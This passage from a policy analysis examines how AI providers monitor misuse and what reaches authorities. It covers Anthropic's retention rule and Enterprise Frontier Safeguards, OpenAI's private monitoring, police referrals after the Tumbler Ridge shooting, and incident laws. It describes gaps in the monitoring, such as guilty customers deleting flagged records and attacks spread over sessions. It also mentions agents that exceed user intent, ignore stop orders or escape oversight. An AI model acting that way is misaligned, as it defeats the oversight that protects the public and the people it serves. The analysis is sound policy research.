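These tests show that private analysis can recover common topics when there is enough data. Most of the harms that would interest a public authority are harder to find. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for identifying a single example of extreme misuse. The minimum group sizes in all these analyses would remove the lone bird-flu researcher's conversations from the results even before anyone added noise.

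Disguised harm is a different problem because a summary describes what a conversation appears to be about. Clio would probably have put the AI-played dating profiles into a large group of companion chats. That label would be accurate, but it wouldn't help the people paying for messages. Clio's test set of harmful chats was mostly openly harmful requests, such as advice on cheating in exams or making illegal drugs. A fairer test would include disguised harm, such as polite delivery notices used in a fraud.

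Combining several attributes might expose such a scheme. However, *SHIP* (2026), which compares five differentially private methods, including Urania, notes that existing work mostly handles one attribute at a time. An authority could learn that refund messages and Portuguese conversations had both increased, but not whether they were the same conversations.

The main evidence on harm spread over many accounts comes from Anthropic's own investigations, which it ran with Clio's privacy protections partly switched off. They covered one company's traffic, so they provide no evidence about campaigns that use several providers. The published Clio results and the 2026 pilot left out business and API customers. Anthropic does run Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, excluding certain customers with zero data retention, but Tamkin and colleagues published none of those results. Google's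 two deployments analysed its consumer products. So none of these tests covers people who reach a model through a downstream developer.

A provider could test this directly by mixing an artificial scam into a million ordinary API conversations. It could vary the scam's size from ten to ten thousand conversations, spread those conversations over more or fewer accounts, and disguise some as customer service. It could then measure the share of these scams that analysts found at each value of ε and the number of innocent groups they investigated.

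## Systems deployed in 2026 that scan without human reading

Clio and Urania show a company what large groups of people do with its model. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began releasing narrower software for business customers. It searches stored conversations for signs of serious misuse and raises an alert without any employee of either company reading the text. Both companies say they built such software because some attacks can't be recognised from any single request.

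### Attacks spread over many requests

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations. According to the summary in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A filter that scores one request at a time would have assessed each small task without the context of the overall plan or the earlier theft.

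Stolen accounts cause a similar problem. In another case in the report, Anthropic found that criminals had used one company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests sent with a stolen key appear to come from a respectable customer, and each may look ordinary. The sign of theft is a change in use over time, such as when a retailer's account that has written product descriptions for a year suddenly starts probing other companies' networks.

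These cases show that attackers spread their work out, but not how many attacks single-request filters miss. The cases also involve weaker models than the ones the new systems mainly cover. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, during the reporting period, and it credits the extra safeguards on those models. The safeguards may be the reason, but Fable had been on sale for less than three months when the period ended in August, and Anthropic can only count the misuse it detects.

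### The 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its strongest models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of them: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Any commercial customer can use the Fable models, but only approved partners can use the Mythos models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, mainly against cyberattacks and biological misuse.

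The rule applies on every platform that offers these models. Anthropic says it changes retention only for organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR), since the company already kept conversations from its consumer apps. An organisation that refuses retention gets an error when it sends a request to Fable. But it can turn retention on for one workspace and keep ZDR in the others, so a law firm could use Fable for marketing and an older model for client files.

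Anthropic's own reviewers face limits and leave a tamper-proof record whenever they open a conversation. Eligible customers can also encrypt the data with their own keys and receive audit logs showing who opened it. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it, the company needs it for a safety investigation, or the law requires the company to keep it.

Anthropic argues that it must store data for a "meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company never argues for 30 days in particular. Thirty days would have covered the three weeks in which the criminals used the stolen key, but it would not be long enough to connect two steps of an attack five weeks apart.

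The biggest exception is temporary. Many regulated businesses could not accept the rule, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR until it had an alternative ready. AWS says this arrangement lasts until 31 December 2026 on Amazon Bedrock. It covers customers' own internal business applications, though some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check this traffic, and the company can withdraw the arrangement if it detects misuse. But the classifiers judge each request individually, a method Anthropic considers inadequate for these models. Some large customers have therefore been using Fable for several months without the monitoring the rule was meant to provide.

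### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The alternative is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which Anthropic announced on 1 September and opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. EFS still requires prompts and responses to be kept for 30 days, but the customer stores them.

Suppose a thief steals an insurer's Claude key and uses it for two weeks to probe other companies' networks. EFS would work roughly like this:

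1. Each request goes to the model as usual, and the real-time classifiers can still block an answer.
2. The system writes an encrypted record of the exchange to the insurer's own cloud storage and promptly deletes its temporary copy. The record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning.
3. Automated software reads the stored records and looks for patterns across them. It searches for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, for signs of stolen credentials, and for AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.
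4. When it detects a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". This is an alert with the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses.
5. The insurer's security team retrieves the Safety Case from its storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software that already collects its other security alerts. The team investigates and reports back to Anthropic.

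In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes that last step as a review of the flagged transcripts by the customer's own staff. But according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), a Brazilian report on the system's documentation, the customer's staff cannot read the sealed records directly. The team may look up the transcript IDs in its own application's logs. If so, an insurer that kept no such logs would know that something was wrong but not what the thief had asked for.

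Accounts of what Anthropic receives have changed. In September, Help Net Security wrote that the signal went to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic read it. In November, Metz reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the related data. Abdullahi likewise writes that Anthropic receives "monitoring metadata". None of these accounts lists the fields in that metadata. The fields would matter to an authority because an alert with the customer's name, a category and a time would be enough for a safety signal, but a count alone would not.

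A clause in Anthropic's developer guide allows the company to keep flagged sessions for two years "regardless of arrangement", with no exception for EFS. This is hard to reconcile with the promise that the company keeps no copies. The clause may be left over from older terms. If it does apply, Anthropic would still hold the conversations of most interest to an investigator.

#### Who runs the scans

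Anthropic operates the safeguards on its own platform, including the version it sells through AWS. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs them, and Pogorelec reports that all the data stays within that company's environment. If this is literally true, the alert doesn't reach Anthropic either, but Metz makes no such exception. Support for Microsoft's cloud is still to come.

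The EFS beta covers less than the September announcement suggested. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* said EFS would support Claude Code and Claude Enterprise as well as the cloud platforms. According to the beta documentation for Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers only ordinary requests there through the Messages API, the main interface for sending prompts to Claude. The API rejects batch jobs from EFS customers, and Anthropic's hosted agent service is unavailable to them. EFS does not cover uploaded files, so Anthropic stores them under its usual terms.

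Customers can choose customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review separately, so two companies that both use EFS may have quite different protection.

#### The 15-minute scans

Only Metz reports how often the software scans or for how long. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told her that it would do "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data. Anthropic's announcement instead describes a "rolling window of traffic", and Help Net Security noted that the company had not disclosed the window's length.

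The two descriptions are compatible if a scan takes 15 minutes to go through up to 30 days of records. The software could then connect the first and last days of the insurer's break-in. This reading seems much more likely than one in which each scan covers only 15 minutes of traffic. Such scans would split the 30 days into 2,880 separate pieces, and no piece would contain two requests from a thief who sent one every 20 minutes, which would defeat the purpose of storing the data. The word "occasional" also doesn't specify the delay before a scan. Criminals in the threat report went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a daily scan would usually be too late to stop them.

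### OpenAI's two systems

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 as an alternative to making customers give up zero data retention (ZDR). It looks for patterns across related interactions, such as someone repeatedly testing the safeguards, several accounts working together, or an agent that carries on after its user tells it to stop. The conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the conversations itself, encrypted with keys only the customer has.

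OpenAI has been clearer than Anthropic about who receives what. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that thinks an alert is wrong can check its own records and choose to share some of them in an appeal. OpenAI's staff never get the text unless the customer shares it this way. The existing exception for images that may show child sexual abuse still applies.

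OpenAI must therefore decide with very little information. "Offensive cyber, high severity" could describe a criminal or a security company testing a client's defences with permission. Cutting off the account may harm an innocent customer, but waiting for an explanation gives a guilty customer more time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted at the time of the preview that OpenAI had provided few details, including on how it would handle false positives.

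Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told customers and reporters a technical white paper would follow in September. The rollout began that month, according to iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), but the paper does not appear to have come out. Without it, outsiders don't know where the scanning software runs, how far back it looks, or what prevents OpenAI from changing it to return more than a category. Tetali has argued in general terms that encryption and remote attestation can let companies prevent misuse without broad access to user data. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that its system relies on them, though that would be a reasonable guess.

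Private Inference is meant to go further by hiding prompts and responses from OpenAI even while the model answers. It runs the model in an isolated hardware environment, such as an enclave. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November that a few customers were testing it. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese report on the announcement, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the technical design, the customers, the price or a launch date. The project's leader said the company was acquiring more confidential-computing capacity to expand.

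If Private Inference works as intended, OpenAI could not run even a single-request classifier on the text unless the classifier also ran inside the protected environment. Remote attestation could in principle prove to an authority which classifier was checking the traffic, which no provider's contract can do at present. But a mistake in the classifier would be harder to find, because no one at OpenAI could read the conversations it had passed.

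### Who stores, reads and investigates

| System | Who stores the text | Who holds the keys | Who gets the alert | Who investigates | Is an authority told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule, on its own platform | Anthropic | Anthropic, or the customer if it adds its own key | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Only if Anthropic decides to, or the law requires it |
| EFS run by Anthropic | The customer | The customer | The customer; Anthropic gets an alert without the text | The customer | No automatic route |
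| EFS run by AWS or Google | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer | The customer; accounts leave it unclear whether Anthropic does | The customer | No automatic route |
| Private Safety Processing, customer storage | The customer | The customer | The customer; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer; OpenAI decides whether to act on the account | No automatic route |
| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage (in development) | OpenAI | The customer | As above | As above | No automatic route |
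| Private Inference (early trial) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Images of child sexual abuse are the exception to the last column. US law requires OpenAI and other providers to report apparent cases, which explains OpenAI's exception to ZDR. AWS may likewise store an image that its software flags on Bedrock and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit clearinghouse, or to a relevant authority. A provider can therefore promise its customers zero retention and still report a narrow category of content to outside bodies, provided the law defines that category exactly.

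For every other kind of harm, the alerts go only to the customer and the companies that supply the model. The companies' announcements and the press coverage up to early December describe no feed to a regulator, a safety institute or the police.

### No published error rates

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or an outside audit for these systems. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried EFS before the beta, but no results from those trials are public. Anthropic also consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Help Net Security describes this as design feedback from large buyers who chose to take part. These customers had no obvious way to estimate how many attacks the system would miss, though they were well placed to judge whether it met their privacy rules,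 and some publicly praised it for that.

False alarms matter more here than in a private count because someone has to investigate each one. The detector of hijacked agents raised about 12 false alerts for every true one on traffic in which 2% of cases were attacks. A bank would hope for a far lower attack rate, which would increase the share of alerts that are false, and its analysts could then spend nearly all their time investigating false alerts about their colleagues.

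Customers' reports to Anthropic could provide some of the missing figures. If security teams confirmed 50 out of 600 Safety Cases, about 8% of the alerts would have been right. Anthropic could publish that number without reading any conversations. However, it would depend on honest and careful reviewers, and it wouldn't measure how much the software had missed. To estimate that, Anthropic could ask a few customers for permission to run simulated attacks through their accounts, some over an afternoon and some over six weeks, and count how many led to a Safety Case.

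### Turning alerts into telemetry

The smallest addition would be a regular count. OpenAI already receives a category and severity for each alert, and Anthropic receives metadata that presumably includes something similar, so neither would need access to any text. Because EFS handles customers one organisation at a time, an authority could ask how many organisations had at least one confirmed case of, for example, credential theft.

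Each organisation can change that count by at most one, so a provider can protect whole companies with little noise. For four quarterly counts with a total ε of 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 6, which is tolerable if 60 organisations had a confirmed case. Reporting three categories of harm each quarter would raise the standard deviation to about 17, because one organisation could appear in all three. Weekly counts would be too noisy to use, so these reports can help an authority follow trends but not respond to an attack.

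Establishing which cases are confirmed takes more work than calculating the total. The scheme would need shared definitions, as any joint count does, and customers would have to submit their verdicts in a standard form.

Detecting a campaign across customers would require a bigger change. The transcript ID in a Safety Case works only within the storage it refers to. If a thief stole keys from four insurers, each might get its own Safety Case without learning about the others. Anthropic says that its monitoring works across accounts, but it has not explained whether the software compares different customers' records when each customer has its own storage and keys. An alert could include a marker, such as a scrambled version of a server address that the attacker's agent contacted, and companies could compare markers through private set intersection. But each marker would take a little content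 out of the storage, which customers chose because their content would stay there.

An authority would also need the evidence to be preserved, because an official who hears about a pattern in week six may find that the customer has already deleted the relevant records. A provider could ask the customer to keep the flagged transcripts when it sends a severe alert, or could make keeping them a condition of using the model. The provider would have no text to hand over, so the authority would seek it from the customer through whatever legal process applies.

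Without such additions, EFS may leave authorities with less information than they get today. Anthropic shared intelligence "with authorities and industry partners, where appropriate" after the operations in its September report, and it could describe those operations in detail because its investigators had studied them. Nobody could have worked out from a category, a status and some transcript IDs that one agent was handing tasks to others or that it was saving passwords between sessions. When a customer uses EFS, its own security department will have that knowledge, and the department usually gains nothing by publishing it and has several reasons to keep it private.

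### When the customer is the suspect

EFS works best when the customer is the victim. The insurer in the example wants to stop whoever is using its key, knows which of its employees should have access, and can cancel the key in minutes. Its staff can probably investigate that case better than Anthropic's could.

The incentives get worse when the insurer could be to blame. Suppose one of its AI agents broke into a supplier's database without being told to. The security team would want to fix the agent, but the legal department might want as few people as possible to know about the break-in. Because the team reports the outcome to Anthropic, it could close the case as a false alarm, and Anthropic could not check.

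A customer that is deliberately misusing the model gets a warning. A fraudulent biotechnology company, for example, would receive a Safety Case with the category "biological" and a list of the transcripts that triggered the alert. It could then delete its records, move to another provider and avoid triggering the same alert again. The sealed format might stop its staff from reading the records, but the company would still own the storage and the keys. Anthropic's API already refuses Fable requests from organisations whose retention settings don't meet the 30-day rule, so a company that switched off its storage would probably lose access to the model, but the records it had deleted would still be gone.

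Both providers have partial defences. EFS is open only to eligible organisations, and throwaway accounts like the dating-app studio's would presumably not qualify. Each provider also gets its own alert on at least some platforms and can suspend a customer without the customer's consent. OpenAI's published design makes this explicit. But suspension ends only one company's access, and an authority that never hears about it cannot find out whether the same people have signed up elsewhere.

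Resellers and downstream developers fall in between. Anthropic is working to support other companies' products under EFS. A software company that offered Claude this way might receive the alerts about its clients' users. It may have no part in the misuse, but it would be investigating its own paying customers.

A telemetry scheme could deal with a guilty customer by sending the most severe alerts to an independent reviewer before the customer, or by delaying the customer's copy. The reviewer could hold an emergency key that opened only the flagged transcripts and left a record the customer would see later. This would help in cases of biological misuse, where investigators might lose their only evidence if the customer were warned. It would also break the promise EFS rests on, because Wells Fargo and the other banks agreed to automated scans on the understanding that only their own people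 would read what the scans found. A scheme limited to one or two categories, with the delay written into the contract, would at least let the banks decide whether to accept it. But because false-alarm rates are unpublished, they could not know how often an outsider would read an innocent employee's work.

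## Records of what authorities receive today

Alerts from the new private monitoring systems go to customers and AI companies, but public bodies already receive other information about how people use AI. Companies refer some users to the police, report images of child sexual abuse, answer legal requests for data and, in some places, must report serious incidents. They also publish accounts of operations they have shut down. OpenAI has published a volume for four of these flows:

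| Flow | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Deadline | OpenAI's latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police referral | Staff judge that a user poses a credible and imminent risk of violence | Conversation text, perhaps account details | Police | None fixed | Over 200, July–September 2026 |
| Child abuse report | The company finds apparent abuse material | The material and account information | The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) | As soon as reasonably possible | 126,597, January–June 2026 |
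| Answer to a government request | Legal process or an emergency | Account records or conversations | The agency that asked | Depends on the request | 794 requests, January–June 2026 |
| Threat report | The company decides to publish a case | A description of the operation | The public, sometimes partners | None | Over 40 networks, February 2024–October 2025 |

### Referrals to the police

OpenAI gave its referral figure in a post on 30 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the post did not break the figure down by outcome or place. So outsiders can't tell how many referrals led the police to a real threat, or whether any involved people who used the model through another company's product.

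Rijo pointed out that the post had no baseline either, but a rough one exists. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI used to make about 15 to 30 referrals a year. Two hundred in a quarter equals 800 a year, or 27 to 53 times as many. The earlier figure comes from unnamed insiders who may have counted differently, though that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The increase is poor evidence of more violence among users, because OpenAI loosened its criteria in the meantime and would have referred more people anyway.

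Mint also reports that OpenAI staff disagreed about the old criteria. In the summer of 2025, they reviewed about ten cases to decide which kinds to refer to the police. Investigators wanted to refer far more cases, while the legal team argued for more privacy. The company worried that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person and their family. OpenAI had referred a Tennessee student who appeared to be planning a school shooting, but not a Texas teenager who role-played one for hours and uploaded a map of his school and photos of himself with a gun. As far as employees know, the Texas teenager has not attacked anyone, but that doesn't show whether the decision was reasonable at the time.

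HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that all the referrals in the third quarter concerned credible and imminent attack planning. It attributes the figure to evidence at a UK public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024. The article gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so its wording is weak evidence of what OpenAI counted.

Some warnings go to families instead. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* describes alerts to parents when the company closes a linked teenager's account over violent threats. Bot Mutiny dates this change to July 2026. OpenAI didn't say in its October post how many accounts it had banned, so readers can't compare the 200 referrals with the cases it handled in other ways.

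Anthropic contacted the authorities about the Florida woman who threatened a sheriff's office, but a single case can't show how often it makes referrals.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to a later lawsuit described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), it flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". Reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer the case to the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

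The lawsuits give a less favourable version of events. One complaint alleges that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, but they chose only to deactivate the account (Michigan Public, 2026). Both versions could be true, because managers may have applied the company's threshold more strictly than the reviewers wanted. No court has yet decided what happened.

On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, by then 18, killed eight people and herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) statement *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026) lists six victims at the school and two at a home, though some reports place all eight deaths at the school. The number of injured is less certain. The B.C. government (2026) says the attack wounded 27 people. The day after the attack, police reported two seriously injured victims and about 25 people with possible injuries, but said medical checks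 at the local clinic had found no discernible physical injuries. The province may have added the two figures together, or doctors may have found injuries later.

After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account and shared it with the police. The company's system for detecting banned users who return had missed her. Detecting her would have been even harder if she had used an app built on OpenAI's API, because the company might have had only a coded user ID. The episode also suggests that authorities sometimes need to give information to providers, since OpenAI found the second account only after the police had named her.

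O'Leary's letter of 26 February described revised criteria under which OpenAI may refer someone who has not discussed a target, a weapon and a time. OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under these criteria. It now also consults mental-health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the software's thresholds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police.

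#### The lawsuits

Victims' families filed seven suits in a federal court in California on 29 April and another thirty on 2 September. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI on 21 September. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts this from court records as the 38th case. The province wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a new school, among other costs. Its first claim, that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police, relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California decision about a psychotherapist whose patient had threatened someone. Sharma notes that no court has applied the duty from that decision to an AI company.

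The province also alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly, a claim that could affect telemetry more directly. If courts accept this theory, a provider that promises an authority regular safety signals might be liable for each one it misses, and it would avoid that particular claim by promising nothing. A telemetry law would probably need to say whether sending signals creates a duty to catch everything. Otherwise, companies may prefer to promise as little as possible.

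In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suits and keep the chat records sealed. The company argued that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games, according to McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026). On 3 December the judge ordered the release of the records, with narrow redactions of material such as advice on making explosives and other weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that neither the police nor the province had asked to keep them sealed. The criminal investigation was still open in July, according to the RCMP's *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation* (2026).

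Ten months after the attack, the public will be able to read most of what the shooter wrote, because people sued. No existing reporting duty would have required even a short warning to the police in June 2025.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material is the only category in which AI companies send authorities a large and steady flow of reports. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent NCMEC 126,597 of these legally required reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. This is about 700 reports a day, compared with two or three police referrals.

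Zero data retention does not block these reports to NCMEC, because OpenAI makes an exception for flagged images. Without that exception, a reviewer would have nothing to check and NCMEC would have nothing to investigate. The exception covers only images, so a written request for abuse material could still be lost once the model has answered.

The company had made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, so the number rose by 69% in a year. More people may have used OpenAI's models, its software may have improved, or abuse may have become more common. The totals alone don't show how much each of these contributed, or how many reports concerned ChatGPT and how many came from other companies' products.

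Better detection can change the number of flags even when the amount of abuse stays the same. In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier, developed with NCMEC, that flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). These figures imply that each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be correct, since the same number of true cases is spread over 52% as many flags. Reports to NCMEC need not fall by half, because human reviewers would have discarded many of the false flags anyway. A government that counted flags would see a large fall even though the number of confirmed images had not changed.

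OpenAI also issued guidelines to help developers register with NCMEC and make their own reports. But if OpenAI and a developer both report the same image, adding their totals counts it twice. An authority that collected figures on fraud from both providers and developers would have the same problem.

### Requests from governments

Authorities can also ask for data. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for non-content information such as account details, 146 requests for content, and 28 emergency requests. Its policy for these requests allows disclosure under valid legal process, or when the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

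These requests help an investigator who already has a suspect, a username or a conversation. They are of little use for discovering an unknown scam, because the authority must know what to ask for. The headline figures count requests instead of people or harms, so one request about a large fraud ring counts the same as one about a single stolen phone. Requests may rise only because more detectives have learned that ChatGPT keeps records.

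An increase in customer-held logs could reduce the information available from OpenAI without reducing the number of requests.

### Laws on incident reports

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act already require some AI companies to report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. The EU column below covers the general-purpose models that the EU AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones.

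| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases such a risk | A list close to California's | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights |
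| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Recipient | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Published totals | An anonymised annual summary, from January 2027 | An annual report | None required |

Under California's law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Even if the law had applied earlier and more people had been killed or injured, the Tumbler Ridge attack would probably not have counted, because a person carried it out with guns.

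The three cases from Anthropic's threat report wouldn't have to be reported to California's Office of Emergency Services either, though each could interest a public authority. The dating-app studio deceived at least 25,000 people, but its users lost small sums. The bird-flu researcher had not caused any known harm. The Alibaba-linked campaign copied Claude's answers, but the only theft on California's list is of model weights.

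The EU's definition is broader because it includes incidents that lead indirectly to a death. A shooting in France that a model had helped someone plan could count, if the provider learned of the model's role. But the provider may never learn of it if the person used the model through another company's app. Reporting deadlines under the code of practice start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, so a provider that sees little of how its model is used could report almost nothing and still comply fully.

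A California report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description, and must state whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. It need not include the number of accounts, the volume of traffic or similar attempts that failed. The first annual summary will therefore list or count rare disasters, if there were any. Readers could not use a count of zero to judge how much fraud occurred.

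OpenAI's voluntary incident reports have a lower threshold. They cover unauthorised actions by a model, escapes from oversight and unplanned coordination between AI systems. According to The Standard, OpenAI published six cases in September, including one in which a model answered a question by citing a document it had created itself. Such reports can help a safety institute understand how models fail, but they do not cover what customers do with the models.

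### Voluntary channels

Published threat reports contain the best detail on misuse. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes an influence operation run by someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI discovered the large, well-funded campaign through the activity of a single ChatGPT user. The report also warns that such operators may use several AI models at different stages, so even a thorough report from one company may cover only part of an operation.

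The number of published cases is a poor measure of misuse. OpenAI's Nimmo counted more than 40 disrupted networks, presumably counting each once regardless of size. By that method, the campaign of more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic reported would also count as one. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and a new kind of case makes a more interesting report than another copy of a familiar scam. OpenAI rates influence operations on a numbered scale, and Bot Mutiny notes that the company recently gave a Russian operation Category 5, the highest rating it has given so far. A shared scale for fraud and cyberattacks would let an authority compare cases, but the authority would still need to know how many cases the companies had left out.

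Companies also exchange information in private. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has had an information-sharing agreement since 2025. Its members share information about flaws in their safeguards, threats and worrying new capabilities. The threat information is the closest to telemetry because it can describe how attackers use models. But the companies share it with one another, so a regulator would have to rely on a member to pass it on.

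Government researchers can test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before and after release, under agreements the companies signed in 2024 with the body now called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These tests can show whether a model is able to write a working cyberattack, but not how many customers asked for one last month or how many of those requests came through resellers.

The White House accord of September 2026 focuses on companies' own controls. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither commitment by itself gives the government figures on misuse. An auditor could in principle check how a provider counts misuse, which would make any later figures more credible.

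### No rate of misuse for APIs

None of these records gives authorities regular figures for API misuse together with the total use in which it was found. The lack of usage figures already affects public debate. The Southport Inquiry received a list of more than 30 cases in which AI had reportedly helped people involved in mass-casualty attacks or plots. Asked about the cases by counsel, Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, said the number was unsurprising because ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot. He may be right, but the inquiry would need comparable usage figures for the other models to check his explanation.

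The inquiry also heard that ChatGPT refused 48% of test requests for information on carrying out terrorist attacks, while other models refused 80%. These percentages measure how models respond to a researcher's questions, but not how often real users ask such questions or whether the answers help them.

Suppose provider A reports 120 confirmed fraud accounts among its API customers and provider B reports 60. A has 400,000 active customers and scans all of them, so its rate is 0.03%. B has 50,000 customers, half of them under terms that prevent it from comparing requests over time. If all 60 cases come from the half B can check, the rate there is 0.24%, eight times A's, even though A reported twice as many cases. B can't tell whether fraud is more or less common among its other customers.

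A useful quarterly report would include the number of confirmed cases, active customers and requests, the share of traffic the provider can analyse, and any change to the classifier or the definition of fraud. It would list resellers separately because one reseller account may represent thousands of customers. A provider could calculate most of these figures from its billing and monitoring systems without reading any more conversations, but where customers hold the logs, it would need their help to confirm cases.

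OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data" on how it detects and responds to community safety issues. If the report separates API traffic from ChatGPT traffic and gives the number of users behind each figure, it could provide the first part of such a record. But the plans announced in October focus on violence in ChatGPT, so a consumer regulator may still have no figures on fraud committed through other companies' apps.

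## Comparable reporting systems in other industries

No AI company yet sends regular figures on misuse to an authority, but other industries have reported possible harm to US authorities for years. Banks report suspicious customers, online platforms report images of child abuse, health insurers answer the drug regulator's queries, and airlines pool data from their flights.

### Banks and suspicious activity reports

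US banks must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they know or suspect that a transaction of more than $5,000 breaks the law. A SAR identifies the people involved and explains what the bank found suspicious, so its closest equivalent in AI is a referral. Banks must also file a currency transaction report when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not it looks suspicious. Both reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million currency transaction reports in one year.

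The bank keeps the full account records, while FinCEN stores the reports in a central database that 464 agencies can search. Those agencies, and a few federal agencies that have integrated the data into their own systems, ran more than 63.9 million searches in the year. The design does not hide individuals from the government, so privacy depends on rules about who may search and why. FinCEN has not always enforced those rules. The Treasury inspector general's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found that 11 agencies had complete copies of the database in 2019 and had opened them to about 35,000 users. FinCEN had no record of why it began giving out copies, and it never checked whether the agencies still needed them. It has since agreed to reassess each agency every five years.

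A central database is also a target for attackers. *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* (Otto, 2026) reported in November that FinCEN was investigating an intrusion and had shut down some systems, though banks could still file reports.

#### Protection for banks that report and share

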